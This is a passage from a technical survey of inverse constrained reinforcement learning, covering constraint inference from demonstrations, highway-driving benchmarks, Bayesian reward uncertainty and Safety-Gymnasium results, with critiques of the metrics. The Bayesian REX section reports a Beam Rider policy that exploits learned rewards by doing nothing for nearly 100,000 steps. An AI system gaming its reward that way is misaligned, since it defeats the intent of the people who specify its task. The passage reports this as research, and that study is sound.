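ICRL takes the reward as known and treats a shortcut that no demonstrator uses as probably forbidden. For example, suppose the walls on a grid leave three routes from start to goal. The direct route goes through a middle square and takes four moves. The other two go around that square, one to the north and one to the south, and take six moves each. Every move earns −1. A common model of human choice makes the probability of a route proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the route's total reward. If the middle square is allowed, this model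 predicts that people take the direct route about 79% of the time and each detour about 11% of the time. The probability that ten people would all avoid the direct route is then about one in five million, so seeing them do so is strong evidence that the middle square is off limits.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a formula. Let $C$ be a set of forbidden situations and actions, and let $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ be 1 if the path $\xi$ avoids all of them and 0 if it doesn't. Then

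$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi').$$

The method chooses the $C$ that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If any demonstration breaks $C$, that probability is zero. Otherwise it rises as $Z(C)$ shrinks. The best $C$ therefore allows every demonstration and rules out as much as possible of what an unconstrained person would probably have done. In the example, forbidding the middle square raises the probability of each observed detour from 11% to 50%.

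The formula, taken literally, would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability. They stop when another constraint would bring the predicted behavior only slightly closer to the demonstrations, measured by KL divergence. They prove that this step-by-step method rules out at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size could rule out.

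They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the walkers' reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It also marked three free squares as forbidden and left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked, although the squares it did mark made a path through those unlikely. Unlike the highway experiments, this one has both human demonstrators and a known answer.

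The method can only find rules that stop demonstrators from earning more reward. In a simulated grid where the goal lay to the right, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way. Similarly, drivers who never want to reverse on a highway provide no evidence that reversing is forbidden. Missing a rule becomes dangerous if the learner is later given a different goal.

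### A learned permission function

A list of forbidden squares is impractical for driving, where speed and distance vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes Scobee and Sastry's method as its starting point and replaces the list with a neural network, $\phi(s,a)$. For each situation and action, the network outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations as

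$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R(\xi_i) + \sum_t \log \phi(s_t^i, a_t^i)\right] - N \log Z_\phi, \qquad Z_\phi = \int e^{R(\xi)} \prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\, d\xi.$$

Training alternates between two steps. First, the learner searches for a policy that earns a high reward through actions that $\phi$ permits. The software then raises $\phi$ for the demonstrated actions and lowers it for the learner's. When the learner behaves like the demonstrators, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra penalty discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

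The cost of a whole trip in this approach is $1 - \prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t)$, which is very strict on long trips. If $\phi$ is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the product is 0.37 and the cost is 0.63. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* criticizes this formula because a single unfamiliar step can give an entire trip a high cost, which may make the learner too conservative. Its method scores each step separately. When the learner leaves the situations that the demonstrations cover, the method discourages it from valuing an action more highly than the demonstrated action in the closest known situation. This encourages the learner to return to familiar situations, but it doesn't identify the rule.

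### Habits, violations and filtered records

Suppose the ten people in the grid example all go north because they like the view. Forbidding the southern route would double the probability of each demonstration, making the full set $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times more likely under a rule that doesn't exist. A single person going south would be enough to prevent this mistake. Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule wouldn't prevent it, because the false ban reduces the KL divergence by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, far more than the threshold of 0.1 that they used in their experiments.

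Slow demonstrators cause the same problem. If the researchers' reward counts only travel time, a driver who stays at 110 km/h to save fuel looks just like one obeying a 110 km/h limit. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn constraints that make those demonstrations optimal.

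Such a constraint exists for any demonstrator, however poor, as long as rewards are not negative. Gaurav and colleagues use one in their convergence proof:

$$c(s,a) = d\,\frac{r(s,a)}{J_r(\pi_E)},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $d$ is the cost limit. This treats reward itself as a cost and scales it so that the demonstrator's average cost is exactly $d$. A policy that earns 25% more than the demonstrator then has a cost of $1.25d$, which is over the limit. In effect, the rule is "never do better than the demonstrator". The theorem says that, under certain assumptions, the learner ends up behaving like the demonstrator. It doesn't say that the learned constraint is the real one, and the practical version of the algorithm gives up even the convergence guarantee.

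Violations in the demonstrations can prevent a method from inferring a real rule. If 999 drivers stay below 130 km/h and one drives at 135, Scobee and Sastry's method cannot infer a limit of 130, because the demonstrations would have zero probability under that limit.

Researchers can first remove the demonstrations that violate a rule, but only if they already know the rule. Filtering also hides risk. If a way of overtaking ends in a violation 20% of the time and researchers discard those runs, the remaining data include only overtaking without violations. Scobee and Sastry describe this effect and adjust their model's probabilities to match filtered data. They warn that the adjusted probabilities describe apparent behavior rather than how the world works.

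A record can also fit several rules equally well. If everyone on a crowded road drives slowly, they may be obeying a speed limit, keeping a minimum gap, or both. The difference matters on an empty road, where only the speed limit would still restrict the learner. Other constraints come from the vehicle rather than from any rule. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints, so a learner with a stronger engine would still be limited to 4 m/s².

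### More tolerant and more cautious methods

Gaurav and colleagues handle occasional violations by learning a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. One speeding driver no longer prevents the method from learning the speed limit, but the method can't distinguish a ban that people sometimes break from a rule that allows some speeding. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) instead adds flexibility by learning constraints with different costs for particular actions, places and features.

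Some randomness in the demonstrations can help recover the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues made the demonstrator in a grid world slip in a random direction on some moves. The error in the recovered constraint was 0.08 without slips, 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, and 0.08 when 50% did. They explain that occasional slips expose more of the grid, while frequent slips make the demonstrations too noisy.

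Other methods track how uncertain the inferred rule is. Liu and colleagues' own method, VICRL (variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning), learns a probability distribution over $\phi$ for each situation and action instead of a single value. The learner must satisfy all the constraints sampled from this distribution, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations leave more doubt. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a chosen confidence level, which was 70% in its highway tests.

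Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when each action has a predictable result. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a method on highway traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable and experts act on different preferences.

Such differences between drivers are a problem for any method that infers a single rule for all of them. If half the drivers are cautious and half are fast, a hard constraint has to permit the fastest, and a soft one reflects an average that may not match any driver. A mixture model would sort the drivers into groups and infer a rule for each, but someone would still have to decide which group the learner should follow. Gaurav and colleagues leave demonstrations from multiple experts to future work.

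Safe demonstrations are informative even if nobody knows the reward. Suppose two drivers both keep their average cost within the limit $d$. A learner that tosses a coin before each trip and then drives like one of them has an average cost of

$$\tfrac12 J_c(\pi_1) + \tfrac12 J_c(\pi_2) \le d.$$

This holds for every cost function under which both drivers are safe, so the learner doesn't need to know the correct one. The drivers can also be slow or have odd habits. But the learner must choose which driver to follow once per trip rather than at every step, because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right would lead into the obstacle. The learner can also only blend what the drivers did, so it won't take a shortcut they avoided out of habit.

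Researchers who can arrange the demonstrations have another way to reduce ambiguity. In *DEMONSTRATE*, a paper on robot arms, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) collect one set of demonstrations in which the unsafe region doesn't affect the best path and another in which it does. They learn the robot's objective from the first set, then use it to infer the constraint from the second. Scobee and Sastry did much the same when they recorded people walking with and without the obstacle. Highway recordings lack this contrast because nobody can record the same drivers on a road where safe distances don't matter.

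### A benchmark built on highway traffic

Among the studies discussed here, the most widely reused highway test of these methods is the one Liu and colleagues built. It uses HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements that a drone recorded over German highways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. The software picks a scenario and a car at random, and the learner must drive that car to its destination without leaving the road, colliding or running out of time. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

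Liu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a program they trained to drive within a limit they had set. They did not use the recorded human drivers as ground truth because, they point out, nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers were obeying. Whenever the program broke the limit, they marked the run as infeasible and left it out of the standard dataset. This filtering did not guarantee that the remaining runs earned the highest possible reward.

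This is easy to miss because Liu and colleagues introduce the task as following constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also describes its data as human driver trajectories, but states that they were prepared in the same way as Liu and colleagues' data. If so, a stand-in expert produced those demonstrations too. People supplied the traffic and the cars' starting speeds.

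Liu and colleagues chose two limits by trial, a maximum speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a minimum distance of 20 m from other cars. They would have preferred a speed limit closer to those of most countries and tried 30 and 35 m/s. But in many scenarios the car's recorded starting speed was above 35 m/s, so the learner broke the limit before it took any action. For distance, they considered the advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is about 60 m at the average speed of 30 m/s. With minimum distances of 40 and 60 m, even a program given the rule drove badly and often left the road to keep its distance.

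"Ground truth" here means the limit that the expert program was trained to obey. Researchers can therefore test whether an algorithm recovers a rule that shaped the data. But the limit doesn't establish what counts as safe driving. At 30 m/s, a car covers 20 m in two thirds of a second, so a policy that never breaks the limit could still be tailgating.

The benchmark has two main measures. The violation rate is the share of trips on which the policy breaks the true limit at least once. The feasible reward is the reward that the policy collects without a violation, although the paper describes this in two ways, as the reward collected before any violation and as the reward from trips with no violation. The results were:

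| Method | Violations, speed task | Reward, speed task | Violations, distance task | Reward, distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.13 | 19% | −17.02 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.29 | 33% | 3.84 |
| MECL | 31% | 0.97 | 41% | 2.15 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.90 | 31% | 4.60 |

MECL learns a single permission function. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's driving from the learner's, and GACL lowers the reward when the driving doesn't resemble the expert's. GACL has the fewest violations, but it earns a poor reward because it leaves the road much more often than the others. In the speed task, VICRL has significantly fewer violations than BC2L and MECL, and its reward doesn't differ significantly from theirs. VICRL still breaks the speed limit on about a quarter of its trips, although every demonstration obeyed the limit.

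Collisions don't count as violations on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues report that the methods could not prevent them, especially in the distance task. A low violation rate is therefore not evidence of safe driving in the ordinary sense.

Neither measure checks the inferred rule directly. On small grids, where Liu and colleagues could draw the inferred constraints on a map, most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's. But the constraints were often far from the true ones, and usually forbade too much. A learner can thus infer the wrong rules and still behave correctly on the tested task, and the error may only appear when the task changes.

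They also tested the effect of bad demonstrations, using simulated robots instead of cars. They made the expert take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs contained violations. The learned policies then broke the rule much more often. BC2L and GACL were affected most, while MECL was the most robust until 80% of the runs contained violations. Random errors are probably an easier test than a human habit, such as speeding, that appears in every demonstration.

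### Rules inferred from the recorded drivers

Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 trajectories of recorded drivers from HighD to infer which combinations of speed and distance to the car in front the drivers seemed to avoid. The true rule is unknown, so they judged each method by how rarely it marked the drivers' behavior as forbidden and by whether the inferred rule looked sensible.

All three methods they compared inferred that faster cars need longer gaps. The sizes of those gaps are very different from the benchmark's limit, although both studies used the same dataset:

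| Rule | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' limit | 20 m | 20 m |
| Two-second advice | 40 m | 80 m |
| Gaurav and colleagues' method | 60–80 m | 125–150 m |
| The two other methods | 60–80 m | 160–180 m |

The inferred gaps are measured from the center of one car to the center of the next, so they include roughly a car's length, but this explains only a few meters. A driver who followed the two-second advice would break all the inferred rules. This may be because many of the recorded drivers had little traffic ahead of them, and a long gap on a quiet road doesn't show how close a driver would have been willing to get.

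Unlike Gaurav and colleagues' method, the two other methods also marked some very large gaps as forbidden. No plausible safety rule forbids leaving too much room, so those two apparently treated situations that were rare in the data as dangerous.

The researchers ran a second test on lane changes recorded in ExiD, a similar German dataset. Their method inferred that a car 10 m from the center of its target lane must move toward it at 1 m/s or more, while a car 2.5 m away may move in either direction. This is a fair description of how people change lanes, but it has more to do with completing the maneuver than with avoiding harm. ICRL can return part of the task as a constraint when the researchers' reward leaves that part out.

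### Many plausible rewards

All the ICRL methods above require a known reward, which is often unavailable. The usual solution is to estimate it from demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard technique, which adjusts the weights of a reward function until the behavior it predicts has the same average features as the demonstrations. This gives a single estimate, although many rewards may fit the demonstrations.

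Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, keep a large collection of plausible rewards instead. Their method, Bayesian REX (Bayesian reward extrapolation), starts from recordings of play that somebody has ranked from worse to better. If a candidate reward gives recording $A$ a total of $R(A)$ and recording $B$ a total of $R(B)$, the model's probability that $B$ ranks higher is

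$$\frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}},$$

leaving out a constant for how reliable the rankings are. Totals of 1 and 2 give 73%. A candidate is plausible if it makes the actual rankings probable.

To make this fast, a neural network first summarizes each game image as 64 numbers, and each candidate reward is a weighted sum of them. Testing new weights then requires no further play. With 12 recordings (66 pairs), a laptop generated 100,000 plausible rewards in about five minutes.

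Brown and colleagues then calculate a policy's return under each plausible reward. They report the mean and the 5% value at risk, which is the return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the rewards. This lower bound reflects uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted, not chance events in the game. The bound depends on the 64 numbers capturing what matters in the game.

In the shooting game Beam Rider, the 5% bound revealed a policy that exploited the learned rewards by doing nothing for nearly 100,000 steps. The policy scored 0 points in the game, but under most plausible rewards it earned a little at each step. Its mean estimated return was therefore 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of a trained agent that scored 2,587 points. Its 5% bound, however, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained agent.

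The bound was less reliable in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A policy that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak policy that scored some points. An excellent policy with a score of 401 had a bound of −370, probably because it hit rows of bricks that no demonstration had reached. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of each, the excellent policy's bound rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. A low bound can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that it does things the demonstrations don't show.

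They also recorded human play of deliberately varied quality in Beam Rider and the racing game Enduro. In Beam Rider, the "pessimal" player sought out enemy bullets and never fired at enemies, while the "adversarial" player moved and fired convincingly but tried not to hit anything. In Enduro, the "periodic" driver alternated between passing cars and letting them pass, the "neutral" driver stayed beside the last car, and the "ram" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible at speed.

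| Game | Human play | Predicted mean | 5% value at risk | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider | Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Beam Rider | Adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider | Pessimal | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro | Periodic | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro | Neutral | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Enduro | Ram | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

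Both predictions ordered the recordings consistently with the true scores, and the method did not rank the convincing pretense in Beam Rider too high. All the recordings of a game have the same length, so the method can't have ranked them by how long the player survived. Random guessing would get both orders right about once in 288 attempts, counting either order of the two Enduro drivers who scored 0 as correct. But the test is small, with one recording of each style.

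The order of the predictions is more informative than their sizes. The good Beam Rider player scored almost three times as many points as the bad one, but the predicted mean is only 16% higher. In Enduro, even the good driver's bound is far below zero, so the bound couldn't be used to certify any of these drives as acceptable. A more useful way to compare two drives would be to calculate the share of plausible rewards under which one scores higher than the other.

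The ram driver and the neutral driver both scored 0, so the game's score doesn't distinguish reckless driving from harmless dawdling. Bayesian REX ranked the ram driver clearly lower, as most people would. Enduro's score can't confirm that ranking because it doesn't count collisions separately.

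## Human demonstrations with zero cost: Safety-Gymnasium

The highway studies had either human demonstrators or a known rule, but not both. Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks based on OpenAI's Safety Gym, can provide both because the simulator counts cost at every step no matter who controls the robot.

George Papadopoulos and George Vouros recorded human demonstrations of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks to train SafeQIL (Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning), which they introduce in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. They know of no other public set of human demonstrations for these tasks. Their demonstrator's average cost is zero in all four, and no learner in their experiments matched that in any task.

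### Forty recordings per task

The demonstrator steered the robots by keyboard. In PointGoal1, a simple robot has to reach a goal without crossing hazard zones. In PointCircle2, the same robot earns reward for circling at speed and incurs cost only for crossing a boundary. In CarButton1, a wheeled robot has to press the correct button among hazards and moving obstacles, and in CarPush2 it has to push an object to a goal.

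For each task, every learner trained on the same 40 recordings and practiced in the simulator. The learners received the reward but not the cost, so they had to learn from the recordings what to avoid. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each method three times and tested it for 40 episodes each time.

The researchers could see the cost that was hidden from the learners, and they used it to tune each method's settings toward a better trade-off between reward and cost. This tuning would be impossible if the cost were truly unknown, so the methods may perform worse in that setting.

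### Staying where the human has been

SafeQIL trains a neural network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations rather than from the learner's own practice, and treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. At each step, the learner in effect trains on a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$R = \phi(s)\,r + (1 - \phi(s))\,\ln \phi(s).$$

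The penalty can easily outweigh the reward. SAC, the standard algorithm that ignores cost, averages 27.47 points per episode in PointGoal1, or about 0.027 per step if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step with that reward is worth about $+0.014$ in a state with $\phi = 0.9$ but $-0.023$ in a state with $\phi = 0.8$. A slightly unfamiliar shortcut can therefore look worse than standing still in a familiar place, which may partly explain SafeQIL's low scores.

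SafeQIL combines this penalty with the limit mentioned in the discussion of highway driving: training pushes down the value of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds that of the human's action in the closest demonstrated state. (One formula in the paper selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is probably a slip.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that if the network sorted states perfectly into safe and unsafe, unfamiliar states would get lower values even without this limit. They add the limit because the network gives only probabilities. The proof also assumes that task rewards are not negative, so that they are never lower than the penalties. In the experiments, several methods had negative total rewards.

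They tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time in PointGoal1. Without the limit, the average cost fell from 34.22 to 29.02 and the reward fell from 5.27 to 4.34. They kept the limit because cost varied much less between runs with it, but three runs are too few to measure that variation well.

### The scores

Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost:

| Policy | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
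|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.39 / 0.00 | 24.28 / 0.00 | 14.11 / 0.00 | 7.46 / 0.00 |
| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.06 / 29.28 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −0.62 / 57.20 |
| VICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 26.29 / 5.49 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −9.05 / 55.80 |
| ICRL, setting 2 | 23.21 / 62.60 | 28.36 / 177.88 | 0.31 / 222.01 | 0.00 / 203.10 |
| ICRL, setting 7 | −0.50 / 42.80 | 8.21 / 34.07 | −15.83 / 145.94 | 1.15 / 178.81 |
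| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 0.76 / 87.97 |
| SAC | 27.47 / 49.15 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 1.50 / 245.36 |

VICRL and ICRL are the constraint-inference methods from the highway experiments, and ICRL is tested with two groups of training settings. SAC-GAIL only imitates the human. It trains a network to distinguish the human's steps from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded when its steps are hard to distinguish from the human's.

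The human dominates SafeQIL in every task except PointCircle2, where SafeQIL earned 2.78 more points and incurred 29.28 more units of cost. In CarPush2, the human dominates every method in the table. SAC outscored the human in the other three tasks, but it ranks higher only if each unit of cost cancels out less than about 0.33 points in PointGoal1, 0.09 in PointCircle2 and 0.02 in CarButton1.

In PointGoal1, VICRL and the first version of ICRL did worse than SAC on both measures, even though they had learned from 40 collision-free recordings and SAC had used none.

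A cost limit of 25 per episode, as in CRAX, is common in these tasks. *Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a PointGoal task with episodes of 1,000 steps. SafeQIL's average cost exceeds 25 in all four tasks. Of the 20 average costs for the five methods that learned from demonstrations, only VICRL's 5.49 in PointCircle2 is below 25. These methods were trained without the cost signal, so they could not be optimized for a limit of 25, but their demonstrations had zero cost, which is a stricter standard.

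Algorithms that do receive the cost signal can get a higher reward than this human while staying within the cost limit. The best result within the limit that Kwon and colleagues report is a reward of 19.34 with a cost of 21.71. That policy would rank above the human, whose reward was 11.39, under a limit of 25, but below the human under a limit of 0. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies may have set up the task differently.

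### Where the zeros come from

A cost of zero could mean that the demonstrator was skilled, that they were cautious, or that the researchers discarded recordings with violations. The scores suggest both skill and caution. In CarPush2, the human earned about five times SAC's reward at zero cost, which caution alone can't explain. In the two Point tasks, the human earned only about 41% of SAC's reward, as a careful player might. The keyboard may also have limited the player, because it is a coarse way to steer a robot with continuous controls.

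There are so many clean recordings that they may have been selected. Papadopoulos and Vouros later extended the sets for PointGoal1 and CarPush2 to 320 recordings each, so there are 720 in total, all apparently with zero cost. (One unit of cost in 320 recordings would still round to an average of 0.00, but the standard deviation would be 0.06 instead of the reported 0.00.) If the player had a 1% chance of a violation in each episode, the chance of 720 clean episodes would be $0.99^{720}$, or about one in 1,400. So the player was extremely reliable, had some help, or produced some recordings that didn't make it into the dataset. The paper doesn't report how many people gave demonstrations or whether anyone removed recordings.

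In their previous project, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) collected 40 games per setting in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. They kept a few violations in those datasets, all at the starting position. They also helped the player by adding a "freeze" function to make demonstrations easier to collect. They don't state that the player was human, but a program would have little use for such a function. If the Safety-Gymnasium player could freeze the simulation too, the zero costs show what a person can do with unlimited time to think.

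The explanation matters more when the recordings are used as a baseline than when they are used to train a learner. A zero-cost path shows a learner where it is safe to go, even if the player needed three attempts to produce it. But the human row would be misleading if it left out the failed attempts, because the learners' costs include every test episode.

### A ratio that can rank the human below a costlier policy

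To choose the best method in each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros calculate how much cost a method removes for the reward it gives up, compared with SAC:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta R}, \qquad \Delta C = \frac{C_{\text{SAC}} - C}{C_{\text{SAC}}}, \qquad \Delta R = \frac{R_{\text{SAC}} - R}{R_{\text{SAC}}}.$$

In PointGoal1, SafeQIL's cost is 30.4% lower than SAC's and its reward is 80.8% lower, so its ratio of cost reduction to reward reduction is $30.4/80.8 \approx 0.38$. A higher ratio is supposed to be better, and a method with a higher cost than SAC is invalid.

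The paper gives no ratio for the human. Applying the formula to the human scores gives the first column of this table, while the other columns are the published values:

| Task | Human (calculated here) | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.71 | 0.38 | invalid | 0.12 |
| PointCircle2 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| CarButton1 | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| CarPush2 | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 1.30 |

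In PointCircle2, the human ranks below both SafeQIL and VICRL on cost removed per point given up. VICRL removes 386.71 units of SAC's cost and gives up 32.52 points, or about 12 units per point. The human also removes the remaining 5.49 units but gives up another 2.01 points, or fewer than 3 units per point, which lowers the human's overall ratio. If violations are banned, the human should rank first, because only the human has no cost.

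In CarPush2, the human gets more reward and less cost than SAC. The reward drop is then negative ($-397\%$), and so is the ratio, which puts the best policy last. If a policy had exactly SAC's reward, its ratio would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

The ratio can also be higher for a method that barely improves safety. In CarPush2, the second version of ICRL has a ratio of 1.16, about twice SafeQIL's 0.54, although its cost is more than three times SafeQIL's. It removes only 27% of SAC's cost but gives up little reward.

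Comparing ratios between tasks is also unreliable, because percentage changes in reward depend on where the reward scale has its zero. SAC earned only 1.50 in CarPush2, so VICRL's reward of −9.05 is a 703% drop. Adding 10 points to every score in that task would multiply all its ratios by about 7.7 without changing their order.

A second version of the ratio penalizes unstable results by adding one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracting one from each average reward. In CarButton1, SAC-GAIL leads SafeQIL by 0.68 to 0.64 on the ordinary ratio, but SafeQIL leads by 0.39 to 0.34 on the adjusted one. Papadopoulos and Vouros choose SafeQIL on this basis. The adjustment would also put the human ahead of SafeQIL in PointCircle2, by 1.54 to 1.50, but that comparison is doubtful because the human's standard deviation, as in MetaDrive, presumably measures variation between episodes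 rather than training runs.

The ratio can therefore rank policies that have both less reward and less cost than SAC by how little reward they lose for the cost they remove. It can't show which policy is safest or whether any of them is safe enough. A cost limit directly tests whether a policy is safe enough. Under any limit from 0 to 25, the human ranks first in every task except PointCircle2, where VICRL overtakes the human once the limit reaches 5.49.

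### More recordings, often worse results

More demonstrations would normally be expected to help a learner. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested this with 40, 80, 160 and 320 recordings, adding new ones to the old each time, and conclude that nearly all the methods generally got worse. These are the human's and SafeQIL's results, again as reward and cost:

| Recordings | Human, PointGoal1 | SafeQIL, PointGoal1 | Human, CarPush2 | SafeQIL, CarPush2 |
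|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.39 / 0.00 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 7.46 / 0.00 | −0.62 / 57.20 |
| 80 | 11.37 / 0.00 | 3.17 / 29.50 | 7.92 / 0.00 | −3.38 / 58.10 |
| 160 | 11.72 / 0.00 | 11.30 / 34.14 | 8.59 / 0.00 | −2.63 / 100.13 |
| 320 | 12.42 / 0.00 | 6.64 / 43.91 | 8.96 / 0.00 | −1.67 / 77.28 |

They suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording. If the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left on Monday and on the right on Thursday, the data contain two different actions for nearly the same situation. A learner trained on both may do neither properly. They propose giving the learner a memory of its recent steps so it can identify which strategy it is following.

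Part of the drift was improvement. Because each set contains the previous one, we can calculate the average of the new recordings. The last 160 average about 13.1 points in PointGoal1 and 9.3 in CarPush2, 15% and 25% more than the first 40. If the ± figures are spreads between recordings, these differences are much too large to be chance. The player was still learning during the 40 recordings used as the human baseline, so 11.39 and 7.46 underestimate what the same person could score at zero cost.

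Inexperience also makes the recordings worse evidence for constraint inference, because its effects, like those of habit, can look like obedience to a rule.

The evidence that more data did harm is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In PointGoal1, SafeQIL got more than twice as much reward with 160 recordings as with 40, at almost the same cost, and its ordinary trade-off ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.52. The reported decline appears only in the adjusted ratio, which fell from 0.32 to 0.19 because the runs varied more.

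Retuning is another possible cause. Papadopoulos and Vouros chose a new regularizer weight for VICRL at each dataset size, and a larger weight should make the method forbid less. In CarPush2, they used weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as the dataset grew. Arranged by weight instead of size, the costs rise steadily:

| Regularizer weight | Recordings | VICRL's cost in CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 55.80 |
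| 0.2 | 320 | 97.10 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 145.74 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 195.57 |

PointGoal1 shows nearly the same pattern. VICRL's cost was about 33 at a weight of 0.1, 55 at 0.2, and 63 at either 0.6 or 0.7. The weight therefore seems to explain VICRL's results better than the number of recordings does.

The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the settings fixed and training on 40 recordings from the last session, then on 40 drawn from all the sessions. The mixed set should do worse if drift is the problem, and the last-session set should do better than the original 40 if the problem is inexperience.

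Mixed strategies don't harm every method. In one version of the marble game, Papadopoulos and Vouros deliberately recorded two routes from each starting point, one to the left of a forbidden circle and one to the right. Their earlier method, SCOPIL, averaged 0.025 violations per game in this version, compared with 0.087 in the version without paired routes. But the marble game has only nine actions and is much simpler than pushing an object with a simulated car.

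### Demonstrations made by programs

Most research on learning safely from recorded data uses recordings of programs. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built DSRL, a widely used collection of over 75,000 recordings from 38 tasks. They trained several safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, recorded the resulting policies, and thinned out recordings with similar reward and cost. The recorded behavior therefore ranges from cautious to reckless, and each recording includes its cost.

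Liu and colleagues found that the cost of most algorithms fell as the amount of data increased, the opposite of what Papadopoulos and Vouros report. This fits the drift explanation, since DSRL's larger and smaller sets come from the same pool, with no change of demonstrator between them. But DSRL's learners also receive the cost signal, so the two tests differ in more than the source of the data.

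DSRL rescales both totals:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}.$$

$r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task, $\kappa$ is the cost limit, and $\epsilon$ is zero unless the limit is zero. A normalized cost of 1 means the policy is exactly at the limit. With a limit of 25, SafeQIL's normalized cost in PointGoal1 is $34.22/25 \approx 1.37$, or 37% over the limit.

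The reward formula resembles the human-normalized score for Atari, but the top of the scale is the highest observed return instead of a human's. The highest return may come from an unsafe episode, so 0.5 could be the best normalized reward that a safe policy can achieve. A row of human results would help show how much reward is safely achievable.

The cost formula works poorly for a ban on violations. With $\kappa = 0$, a policy with no violations scores 1. A policy with a cost of 34.22 scores about 35 if $\epsilon$ is 1 and about 343 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so its score depends mainly on the arbitrary constant $\epsilon$.

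Liu and colleagues also average each result over three cost limits, which can hide a failure under the strictest one. For example, a policy with normalized costs of 1.6, 0.6 and 0.5 averages 0.9 and counts as safe.

One of their comparisons suggests a test that is missing from the SafeQIL experiments. They trained behavior cloning on all the recordings and then only on those that met the limit:

| Task | All data: reward / cost | Safe data only: reward / cost |
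|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.65 / 0.95 | 0.43 / 0.54 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.66 / 4.17 | 0.48 / 0.99 |
| CarButton1 | 0.03 / 1.38 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
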